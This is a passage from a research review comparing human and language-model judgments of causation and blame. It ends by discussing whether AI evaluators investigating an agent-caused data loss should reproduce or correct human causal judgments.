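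Legal experience doesn't seem to remove the difference. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 trial judges about identical accidents, and the judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to one with a human driver. They also considered identical injuries more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them. Ames and Fiske found that people similarly exaggerate damage that someone did on purpose, but a desire to punish bad intentions is less likely to explain the exaggeration when a car caused the damage.

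The results are less consistent when a person and a machine share control. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, in which participants blamed the human more than the car when both had made mistakes. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver.

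Drivers have difficulty taking over at once when a car's automation fails, as Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Their participants still blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. On the counterfactual view, this could happen if people imagine an attentive driver braking in time, without asking whether a real driver could have done so.

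Perceived control does not explain all these judgments. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants in total, in which people held the occupant of a driverless car more responsible for an accident than a passenger in a taxi, although neither was driving. The difference came from what participants thought the occupant could have foreseen, not from any control they thought the occupant had. This is a reason to doubt that autonomy alone explains the bank story, where foreseeability ratings mostly rose and fell with causation ratings.

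### Assistants and decision aids

Some AI systems only advise or warn a person, who then acts. *Intelligence brings responsibility* asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant, and another 194 about a driver with an assistant that did not use AI. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible even though it was only a tool, so people also assign responsibility to systems that don't choose their own goals.

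When people use decision aids, researchers can compare how responsible they feel with a measure of how much they contributed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer, 2019) tested a model that calculates a person's share of causal responsibility from the characteristics of the person, the system and the environment. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both participants' measured contributions and how responsible they felt. The model implies that a user contributes little to the outcome when the system is much more capable than they are, even if they formally have a major role.

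People who work with a decision aid can be fairly realistic about how little they add, while people who read about a crash blame a driver who could hardly have prevented it. The studies behind these findings differ in too many ways to show that taking part makes people more accurate, but they suggest that an observer and a user may disagree about what the user caused.

### Why the findings conflict

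Some studies find that people judge humans and machines about equally, or judge machines more leniently. Carro and Lagnado cite work by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado on mental health care, in which people made similar judgments of cause and blame for human and AI agents. They also cite Stuart and Kneer, whose participants blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision in a story about agriculture.

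The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. In the first bank story, people rated an AI and its user, who did different things in the same incident. In the experiments by Franklin and colleagues, people rated a human or a machine that made the same mistake. Carro and Lagnado found that people can rate an AI higher than its user but lower than a person who took its place. The questions also differ, covering causation, blame, liability and whether an action was permissible. People may hold a company more liable because it could pay compensation, without seeing it as more of a cause.

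The type of wrongdoing probably matters too. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, and people may see more ill will in a person who commits it than in a machine. A driving mistake is a failure of skill. People who expect an automated car to drive better than a human will see its mistake as a malfunction that breaks a functional norm, but a human driver's mistake may seem ordinary. This would explain why the machine gets a lower rating than a person for hacking and a higher one for crashing. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two sets of experiments used different stories, questions and participants.

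People also sometimes apply different moral norms to humans and machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist but put a child at risk. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Whether people blame the machine more than the person can therefore depend on which decision the scenario describes.

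The alternatives people imagine may differ in the same way. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people generally judged human drivers' actions in crash dilemmas more permissible than those of self-driving cars. It suggests that participants can easily put themselves in the driver's place and allow for a split-second decision. Someone who assumes that a computer reacts instantly has less reason to make that allowance and can imagine more ways the car could have avoided the crash.

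*Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments* (Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger) gives some support to the idea that the alternatives supplied to people affect how much they blame someone. In an experiment, people blamed an agent more after considering a language model's list of what the agent could have done than after thinking of options themselves. The researchers attribute this to the kind of options the model listed, which differed from those people usually consider.

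## Do language models judge causes and responsibility as people do?

In 2023, Nie and colleagues gave people and language models the same 144 causal stories, taken from 20 papers. A model matched people on a story if it gave the clear majority's answer, or if it was undecided where people were split. A model that always answered "no" would have matched people on about 35 percent of the stories. GPT-4 did best, at 43.1 percent. Claude-v1 matched people on 36.1 percent and GPT-3.5-turbo on 35.4 percent.

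Even a high score would not have shown that a model judges causes as people do. If the person who broke a rule were also the last to act in most of the stories, a model that always picked the last event would usually agree with people even though it ignored rules.

Nie and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each factor affected the answers. Two experts marked which factors each story contained, such as an abnormal event or an omission. The researchers then compared stories with and without each one:

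effect of a factor = average P(yes) with the factor − average P(yes) without it

An abnormal event made people about 25 percentage points more likely to say yes. The effect was larger for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and absent in several small models. People were also more likely to say yes when the norm was prescriptive than when it was statistical, while text-davinci-003 was much more likely to say yes when the norm was statistical. Yet it had the second-highest overall agreement with people, at 41.3 percent.

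These estimates are rough, because stories about rules may differ from stories about statistical norms in other ways. But people and models answered the same stories, so the contrast between them still needs explaining. For small models, misreading the stories explains some of the contrast. When the researchers checked ten causal stories that each of four models had got "wrong", text-curie-001 had misstated the facts in eight and GPT-4 in none.

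### Adding a theory of causation

One way to bring models' judgments closer to people's is to give the models a theory of how people judge. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* does this in three steps. The model first lists the events in the story. It then judges whether each event was necessary for the outcome, sufficient for it, and an actual cause under a definition that can hold some facts fixed. In the same step, it judges whether the event broke a norm and whether someone intended it. Finally, a fixed set of rules turns these judgments into a yes-or-no answer.

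In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate, who works in another department, notices but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. Kate's omission was necessary, because the machine would have kept running if she had oiled it, but it wasn't sufficient without Janet's. Kate broke no norm, but she knew what she was doing, so her omission is a cause under the rules, which matches the benchmark's answer.

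The rules look less reliable for disjunctive cases, where any one of several events would be enough to produce the outcome. When such events happen at once, under the rules the cause is the event that bears the most responsibility, given norms and intentions. If breaking a norm adds to responsibility, the rules favour the abnormal event, whereas people tend to favour the normal one.

The researchers tested the procedure in 2025 on 1,093 stories with yes-or-no answers. Always answering yes would have scored 53.8 percent.

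| Model | Correct without the procedure | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 67.5% |

Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 65.75 percent, lower than every model in the table that used the procedure. The "correct" answer is whatever most people said in the original experiments, so anyone who sides with the minority on a divided story is marked wrong. The models' higher scores therefore don't make them better judges of causation.

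GPT-4o also wrote 930 of the stories by rewriting older ones, and the researchers kept the old answers. They checked a sample of the rewritten stories for errors but didn't rerun the original experiments, so new readers might not give the same majority answers. GPT-4, which scored highest, seems not to have followed the theory closely, because its success depended heavily on whether an event was necessary and very little on whether it was an actual cause.

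### Credit and blame in a team

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba with several theories of how people assign responsibility. The models read about pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. Each description gave the contestants' strength, their effort (the share of their strength they used) and the resulting force. The models rated each contestant's credit or blame from 0 to 10.

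Suppose the box takes a force of 5 to lift. Ann has a strength of 10 and uses 20 percent of it, while Ben has a strength of 4 and uses 50 percent. Each exerts a force of 2, for a total of 4, so they fail. Someone who considers only force will blame them equally, but someone who considers effort will blame Ann more.

What they could have done also counts against Ann. If Ben's effort stays the same, she can lift the box with him by raising her effort to 30 percent, so about 89 percent of the higher levels of effort open to her would have been enough. Ben would have to reach 75 percent, and only 52 percent of his higher levels would have been enough. The theory that best fits people's judgments gives equal weight to effort and to these counterfactuals:

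blame = ½ × (1 − effort) + ¼ × (P(self) + 1 − P(partner))

Each P is the share of higher effort levels at which that contestant would have changed the outcome. Ann's blame is 0.74 and Ben's is 0.41. Across all the failures, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. For successes, a matching formula for credit had a correlation of 0.90.

Force was the best single explanation for seven of the ten models. The table shows how well each theory predicted the ratings of five of them.

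| Model | Failures: force | Failures: effort and counterfactuals | Successes: force | Successes: effort and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

For successes, the two theories usually fit about equally well, so failures are better evidence of which one describes a model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the models may be worse at working out whether more effort would have prevented a failure than whether less effort would have prevented a success. GPT-3.5 may simply have confused blame with credit, since it tended to blame contestants more when they exerted more force.

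A companion paper by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for successes but only 0.46 for failures. An employer who tested the model only on successful projects could easily conclude that it judged teams as people do. When deciding how large a bonus each contestant should get, people based their decisions on effort, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini based theirs mainly on force.

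The models had to answer with a single number, so they couldn't reason in writing about what Ann or Ben could have done. Models that reason before answering might judge more like people, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Following rules and finding patterns

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) let models reason before answering in some tests. They compared more than 20 models with 48 students on questions about general causal laws, not actual causation. In each question, either of two independent causes could produce an effect, just as a storm or a blown fuse can cut off the power.

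If the power is off and you find a blown fuse, you should become less confident that there was a storm, because you no longer need one to explain the outage. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do too little of it. In one study, when students knew the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present lowered their confidence in the other by only about 10 percentage points. The drop was much larger for most language models.

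When an effect has two unrelated causes, people also tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other, even when they know nothing about the effect. A blown fuse in a spare box is not evidence about the weather, but people's answers in the experiments often implied that it was. Most of the models avoided this mistake.

The researchers summarised each set of answers with a formula for how likely the effect is when both causes are present:

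P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. Most models' answers implied high values of m₁ and m₂ and a low b, so they treated the effect as depending almost entirely on the stated causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to assuming that each cause always produces the effect and that nothing else can. The students gave more weight to causes that the description left out.

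That isn't necessarily a bias, because the questions didn't say whether to ignore other causes. It is reasonable to consider, for example, that the power company also does maintenance. The models' approach suits a puzzle better than a real investigation, where the true cause may be one that nobody has listed.

Models can also infer a causal effect that the data don't support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. For example, 40 of 100 patients might recover with a pill and 40 of 100 without it. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, and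 Gemini did so about a fifth of the time.

The models rated invented treatments at least as highly as real ones, so they weren't simply relying on what they knew about real medicines. Carro and colleagues point out that models may avoid the ends of a scale, but this can hardly explain an average of 76. They didn't test people on the same lists, so we can't tell whether the models were more prone to the error than people are.

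These results are compatible with those of Dettki and colleagues, because the tasks were different. Dettki and colleagues asked models to apply a stated causal rule, while Carro and colleagues' models had to tally as many as 100 patients and notice that there was no rule. The two studies also used different models. Reasoning step by step made many of the models in Dettki and colleagues' study more consistent, but Carro and colleagues didn't ask theirs to do so.

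### From responsibility to decisions

In a larger test from October 2026, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues put 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame to 32 models. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses their building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model must rate each person's responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or absent.

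Grok-4.3, from xAI, agreed with the human answers most often, on 58 percent of the questions. Disagreement among people can't explain the low score here, because two psychologists had answered every question and the researchers kept only those on which the psychologists agreed. But two experts are not a sample of the public, and some of the models' disagreement with them may be about where "medium" ends and "high" begins. Most models chose the exact level of responsibility more accurately than that of blame, but they ranked people better by blame than by responsibility.

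Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to detect from this activity whether a character had acted intentionally, had a duty to prevent the harm, and so on. Intention and duty were the easiest to detect. They then shifted the activity in the direction the classifier associated with a factor such as intention. In all five models, strengthening intention or duty tended to raise the blame and responsibility the model assigned, and weakening them tended to lower both, as psychological theories of blame predict. Shifts in random directions didn't have the same effect. These results are better evidence that models use some of the same considerations as people than matching answers are, although the five models are far smaller than those that agreed with people most.

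Among the 23 open models, larger ones agreed with people more, so the gap may close as models improve. The studies described here can't confirm this, because none of the models named in their main results came out in late 2026. There is also evidence that more reasoning doesn't always bring models closer to people.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or another harmful habit. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions in all, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

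| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's responsibility for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the habit | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |
| Rated it unfair to decide by the habit (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Most models chose to allocate the kidney at random. Among the exceptions, Llama-4-Scout nearly always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people overall but chose the patient with the habit about 20 percent of the time, compared with 3.2 percent for people.

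When a model's reasoning version rated the patient highly responsible but chose at random, it usually mentioned that responsibility in its written reasoning and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. Someone who saw only the responsibility ratings would therefore predict the wrong decision. Extended reasoning raised responsibility ratings in five of the seven models, but it didn't make their allocations more like people's.

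The models also held patients much less responsible if the patients couldn't have learned about the risk, but this made little difference to people's answers. The small effect on people is odd, since Kirfel and Phillips found that people make allowances for an agent's ignorance. People may care less about what a patient knew than about whether someone knew they were breaking a rule, or the kidney study may be unrepresentative.

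### Omissions and irrelevant details

People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful omission. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for a related preference for doing nothing. In one dilemma, a car has hit a deer and left it in pain. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if you ask, and in the other, the friend will do it unless you intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should die will say yes to asking and no to intervening. A model that says no in both versions favours inaction whatever happens to the deer, and one that says yes in both favours action.

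| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

These figures, from October 2026, exaggerate how common the bias is. The researchers kept only the 218 of 657 dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played different moral philosophers. The average rate of inaction in both versions was about 30 percent in this set but 17 percent in a random sample. Lee and colleagues didn't test people. They cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models had a stronger omission bias than people, though that study used only 13 pairs of stories.

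Asking a model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle first, reduced the bias on average but also led to more answers that favoured action in both versions. Asking it to imagine the reversed situation made the bias worse. This is surprising because seeing two cases side by side removed most of the effect of pointless rules in Güver and Kneer's experiments, though their participants could read both cases, while the models had to make up the second.

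Irrelevant details can affect models' moral judgments too. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. This doesn't show that a pointless rule would affect a model's causal judgments, but one could test this by giving models the stories about the green cap and the sailor's knot, with and without the rule, in separate conversations.

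Zhu and Lazar think that researchers have underestimated models' moral reasoning, partly by asking the wrong question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9 percent on philosophers' checklists when it discussed a set of dilemmas freely, but the checklists it wrote itself covered 89 percent of the same content. Checklists written by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 percent, so a long enough list may include most of the points without much judgment. The results are still a reason not to treat a single score as the limit of what a model can do.

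### Which agent caused the failure?

Developers can use causal judgments when several AI agents fail at a shared task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) examines whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and identify the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed.

The paper compares three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log. The model can read the whole log at once and name the agent and the step. It can read one step at a time and stop when it finds a mistake. Or it can repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake until one step is left. For a log of 64 steps, the second method may take 64 judgments and the third takes six, but one wrong choice early on leaves the third method searching the wrong part of the log.

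None of these methods reruns the task with the error corrected, so the model has to estimate what would have happened. Reading one step at a time is especially risky, because the first mistake may not be the decisive one. If one agent misreads a date and another corrects it, the task may still fail later for a different reason.

Like the but-for test, the definition fails in cases of overdetermination. If two agents each make an error that alone would have ruined the task, neither error counts as decisive, but a developer who wants to repair the system needs to know about both.

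A model that assigned responsibility by force, as most of those in the box-lifting study did, might also focus on the agent that did the most and miss a checking agent that did almost nothing but could have caught the error. Developers can test whether a suspected step caused the failure more directly than psychologists usually can, by correcting the step and running the task again. Because agents don't behave identically each time, developers would need to run both the original and the corrected version many times and compare how often each succeeds.

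## Should AI evaluators reproduce human judgments or correct them?

Suppose a company permits its AI agent to delete old files, and the agent does so on most nights. One night, a technician switches off the backup, against company policy. The agent then deletes some files that people still need, and nobody can restore them. The company would still have the files if either the agent or the technician had acted differently.

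An AI evaluator that applied the but-for test would count both acts as causes. One that copied people would probably single out the technician. If the two acts have the same sampling propensities as Billy's and Suzy's rides, they get the same causal scores. The necessity and sufficiency model would then give the technician 0.99 and the agent 0.19, and plain correlation would give them 0.94 and 0.10. Even if these scores accurately predict what people would say, whether the evaluator should adopt them depends on what it is for.

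### Predicting, explaining, assigning responsibility and grading

Before the clean-up runs, an evaluator might have to predict whether it will do harm. It can do this without picking out a cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues more generally that people don't need the concept of actual causation for prediction or rational deliberation. The prediction here depends on how likely the backup is to be off, and the policy is relevant only as evidence about that. People imagine broken rules less readily than kept ones, so an evaluator that sampled possibilities the way people do could underestimate the risk wherever people often break the rules.

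In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggested using a separate predictor to estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would violate a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid. Several hypotheses about the world may fit the evidence but imply very different risks, so the method searches for one that is both plausible and pessimistic and uses it to put an upper bound on the risk. If the bound is too high, the system can reject the action. With a 10 percent chance that the backup was off, a cautious system might block the clean-up until someone had checked the backup, and no one would have to decide whose fault a loss would be.

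But a high probability of harm after an action doesn't mean the action makes things worse. A patient may be likely to die with or without an operation. In such cases, a predictor also has to compare the action with an alternative.

After the loss, the company may want an explanation or someone to hold responsible. Summers explains that Hart and Honoré distinguished these two kinds of inquiry. Someone seeking an explanation doesn't know why something happened and needs more facts, as in the early stages of a crash investigation. Someone attributing responsibility selects one of several necessary conditions as the cause. Hart and Honoré thought people rely on the same principles for both, but an evaluator doesn't have to. The technician's breach of policy bears directly on whether the technician should be held responsible for the loss, but it matters to the explanation only if it helps someone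 understand the loss or prevent another.

When grades are used for training, they also affect what the agent does next. A grader that gave the agent almost no causal credit for the loss would do little to teach it to check the backup before deleting files. But if the grader penalised every but-for cause equally, the agent might learn to avoid useful work that it was permitted to do.

A grader clearly should not copy some human judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes an experiment by Cushman about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to them. Participants assigned the runner more punishment when the rival was unharmed than when the rival died of an unrelated cause. A grader that copied them would penalise an agent's attempted sabotage less if something unrelated caused the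 damage.

### What listeners learn from an explanation

The best reason for AI evaluators to reproduce human judgments is that listeners who expect a speaker to choose causes in the usual way can learn more from the choice than the words state. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested this in *Inference From Explanation* (2022), using billiard balls and a story about two coworkers, Billy and Suzy, and a motion detector. In one office, the detector goes off only if both come in, while in another, one person is enough. Their boss has told one of them to stay away, but both come in, and the detector goes off.

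In the first experiment, 154 participants knew how the detector worked but not whom the boss had told to stay away. They read that a witness, Ben, had explained the alarm by saying, for example, that Billy entered the office. They then judged whether Billy was the one breaking the rule or, in the billiard version, whether the ball Ben named was the unlikely one. On a scale where 100 meant that Ben had definitely named the abnormal cause, the average was 85 when both events were needed for the outcome and 41 when either was enough.

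In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which event was abnormal and had to infer the causal structure. They answered on a scale where 100 meant that both events were definitely needed. The average answer was 74 when Ben named the abnormal event and 27 when he named the normal one.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence, predicts inferences like these. When participants chose explanations themselves, 87 percent named the abnormal event if both events were needed, and 33 percent did if either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both events were needed, given that Ben named the abnormal one, is:

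0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

This is close to the average of 74. For the normal event, the calculation is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so participants were less certain than they should have been. The paper gives 0.275, which appears to be a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to the data loss. Suppose the evaluator reports only that the data were lost because the agent ran the clean-up. This is true by the but-for test. But a listener who knows that both events were needed may wrongly infer that the clean-up was unauthorised, and one who knows that clean-ups are routine may wrongly infer that the clean-up alone was enough to lose the data. If the evaluator names only one cause, naming the technician is less misleading.

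*Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations* (Navarre, Konuk and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people learn an unfamiliar rule. The 298 participants watched ten draws from four urns, A, B, C and D, which gave a coloured ball 90, 60, 40 and 10 percent of the time. A player won by drawing coloured balls from both A and D, or one from C. Participants weren't told this rule and had to predict which of the 16 possible combinations would win.

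Some participants saw only the draws and results, while others also read an explanation of each result. One group read explanations based on the cause that both sampling models scored highest, and another read explanations based on contributing causes that the models ranked lower.

| Information | Average correct, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Draws and results only | 11.93 |
| With the causes people would be expected to choose | 12.76 |
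| With other true causes | 11.01 |

True explanations that named unexpected causes made people's predictions worse. A computer selected the explanations that helped, so an AI system can also provide helpful explanations.

But the benefit was small, and neither experiment compared selective explanations with complete ones. Participants could have got all 16 right if Navarre and colleagues had told them the rule. These results support choosing causes as people do when an explanation has room for only one or two, but an evaluator that can report the whole structure doesn't have to leave listeners to infer it.

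The usual pattern may also be less reliable when an explainer doesn't know everything that happened. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to infer the state of hidden variables and choose an explanation. They showed the familiar signs of causal selection, but their preferences departed from predictions in important ways. An evaluator investigating a real failure will often have to do both.

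*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) uses a formal theory of conversation to derive subtle patterns in how norms affect causal judgments. If this account is right, norms affect these judgments partly because of what explanations are for. That would be a reason for an AI evaluator to copy the patterns when it explains something to people, but not when it calculates a risk or a training grade that nobody will interpret as an explanation.

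### Are abnormal causes the useful ones to change?

A second argument for copying people's judgments is that the causes they pick point to good places to intervene. *Looking back to plan ahead* proposes that judging what caused past outcomes helps people gradually learn effective ways to bring about similar ones. This would explain why people focus on rare events that made a difference.

The argument works for the data loss if policy breaches are rare. Suppose the technician disables the backup on 10 nights out of 100, the agent runs its clean-up on 90, and the two are independent. The company will lose data on about 9 nights. Preventing one breach, chosen at random, avoids 0.9 losses on average, while cancelling one clean-up avoids only 0.1. The company also gives up nothing useful by preventing a breach.

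But this calculation depends on how rare an event is, not on whether it breaks a rule. If technicians disabled the backup on 90 nights and the agent ran on only 10, cancelling a clean-up would be nine times as effective as preventing a breach. People might well still single out the technician, just as they singled out the professor for taking a pen even though professors usually took them.

The best place to intervene also depends on what the company can change. It may be easier to make the agent check for a working backup than to make every technician follow the policy. Norm-sensitive causal scores don't measure how much a repair would cost or how likely it is to work, so they can't replace a comparison of the possible repairs.

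### Should courts use the ordinary meaning of "cause"?

The third argument appeals to the law. After applying the but-for test, courts usually ask whether an intervening event relieves the defendant of liability. Summers notes that judges appeal to common sense mostly on this second question, which lawyers call legal or proximate causation. In a 1942 case, Lord Wright held that courts should understand causation as "the man in the street" would, not as a scientist or metaphysician.

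The legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". She and Richard Wright argue that legal causation is really about policy, such as the purpose of the rule that the defendant broke. Summers thinks it is too early to dismiss what judges say, because judges may be following the principles of abnormality and choice. He argues that scholars can use psychological experiments to state these principles more precisely and compare them with decided cases.

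Knobe and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argued in 2021 that the ordinary tendency to select abnormal causes can predict many prominent American decisions on proximate cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anthony Sebok replied that abnormality is not the best explanation of legal causation.

A court that wants to follow ordinary meaning can get it wrong. The US Supreme Court, which says it is following ordinary usage, has held that phrases such as "because of" and "results from" in statutes ordinarily imply but-for causation. *Ordinary Causation* (Macleod, 2019) tested this claim with a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. Respondents used these phrases in ways that contradicted the Court's account and came closer to standards the Court had rejected. An evaluator that copied the public would therefore disagree with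 the Court about these statutes.

John Darley and Paul Robinson argue that criminal law loses moral credibility when it departs too far from the community's views, which may make people less willing to obey it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few researchers in experimental jurisprudence, the study of legal concepts through experiments, think the law should generally adopt lay views. Many treat agreement with ordinary concepts as, at most, one reason among others for defining a legal concept a certain way.

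Güver and Kneer are more worried about ordinary judgments of causation. If "cause" is purely descriptive and norms bias how people use it, courts need to guard against jurors' mistakes. If the ordinary concept is partly normative, courts that want a descriptive one should tell jurors that the legal term means something different. Even a court that allows moral considerations into causation should not want a pointless rule to affect the verdict. Güver and Kneer conclude that courts must limit improper influences. They doubt that legal experts escape these influences, because judges deciding whether an act was intentional show some of the same distortions as lay people.

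The law therefore gives an evaluator a reason to copy human judgments mainly when it has to predict a jury's verdict or apply a standard that is meant to be read in its ordinary sense, and a company investigating its lost data is doing neither.

### The case for correction

Güver and Kneer's experiments with pointless rules give the clearest reason not to copy human judgments. Suppose the technician had followed the backup policy but broken a rule about the colour of staff badges. An evaluator trained to match human ratings might give the technician a higher causal score for this, although the badge made no difference to the loss. Most people who compare such cases side by side don't endorse the effect, so removing it corrects their judgments by a standard they already accept.

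Supersession is a more practical problem, because it can hide a permitted act an investigator needs to know about. With a but-for report, the investigator would look at both the agent and the technician. They might ask why one technician could disable the backup without approval, and why the agent deleted files without checking that anyone could restore them. If the report instead scored the technician 0.99 and the agent 0.19, the investigator would have good reason to start with the technician and might stop there. The company could then retrain the technician, restrict access to the backup and leave the agent's clean-up unchanged. The next time the backup failed, perhaps because of a broken disk, the agent would delete files that nobody could restore.

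The investigator could also misread a score of 0.19 as meaning that the agent did 19 percent of the damage, or that there was an 81 percent chance of losing the data without the agent. Without the agent, the data would certainly have survived.

The but-for report has the opposite problem, because it gives no reason to stop at two causes. The loss also depended on whoever saved the files in that folder and on the company's decision to buy the agent. An investigator can't examine everything, and norms are one way to decide what to examine first.

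Another objection to copying human judgments is that people disagree. In their second experiment, Kirfel and colleagues asked each participant to choose a cause under both structures.

| When both events were needed | When either was enough | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Normal | 80 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 44 |
| Normal | Normal | 16 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 3 |

The pattern that the sampling models predict was the most common, but only 56 percent of participants followed it. This disagreement matters less for an incident like the data loss, where both events were needed. In that kind of case, 124 of the 143 participants chose the abnormal cause, so an evaluator has nearly a single human judgment to copy. Where either event was enough, about a third of participants disagreed with the rest.

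An evaluator meant to reproduce human judgments could predict the whole spread of people's answers instead of a single one. That would be more accurate and would help anticipate how people will react to an incident, but it wouldn't tell the investigator which answer to act on.

### A correct measure also needs a baseline

An evaluator can't avoid all these difficulties by reporting only what would have happened otherwise, because someone has to decide what "otherwise" means, and the result depends on that choice. If the agent had skipped that night's clean-up, the files would have survived the night. If it had postponed the clean-up until the next day, and the backup had still been off, the company would have lost them anyway. If it had checked the backup first, it could have deleted the files safely later.

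The technician's action can also be compared with several alternatives. The obvious one is leaving the backup on. Another is following the policy by asking permission to switch it off. If the technician had a good reason and would have got permission, the same loss might have followed. People use norms to choose among such alternatives, and anyone applying a formal definition of harm must also choose a default. A defender of human judgment can therefore fairly object that "corrected" causal scores may also depend on norms.

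Despite this objection, some baselines can be better than others. An investigator learns nothing about the loss from a baseline in which the technician wears the right badge, because the data would still be gone. An evaluator can also state its baseline and report whether a different one would change the answer. Readers can then question the baseline, which they couldn't do if the norm were hidden inside a single causal score.

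### Reporting the parts separately

A compromise is for the evaluator to report separately whether the outcome depended on each event, whether the event broke a norm, and who is responsible. There is a legal precedent in Wright, in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, which separates the empirical issue of causal contribution from the normative issue of how far legal responsibility extends. For the data loss, the report might look like this:

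| | AI agent | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Did the loss depend on the act? | Yes, compared with no clean-up or one that checked the backup first | Yes, compared with leaving the backup on |
| Did the act break a norm? | No, the clean-up was permitted | Yes, the backup policy |
| Who is responsible? | Perhaps whoever let the agent delete files without a check | Depends on what the technician knew and why they disabled the backup |

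An investigator could use the first row to look for things to fix, and a manager could use the other two to decide whether to discipline anyone. Neither would have to guess how a single score combined the three rows. The report would also show that a permitted act contributed to the loss, a contribution that the norm-sensitive scores understate.

This format takes more work to produce and read. The evaluator needs evidence about policies and people's knowledge that may not appear in any log, and where that evidence is missing, it should record responsibility as unknown. Someone must also decide which of the many but-for causes to include. If the evaluator includes only those that broke a norm, it will again leave out the agent's clean-up. It could avoid this by including any event that someone could feasibly change, whether or not the event broke a norm.

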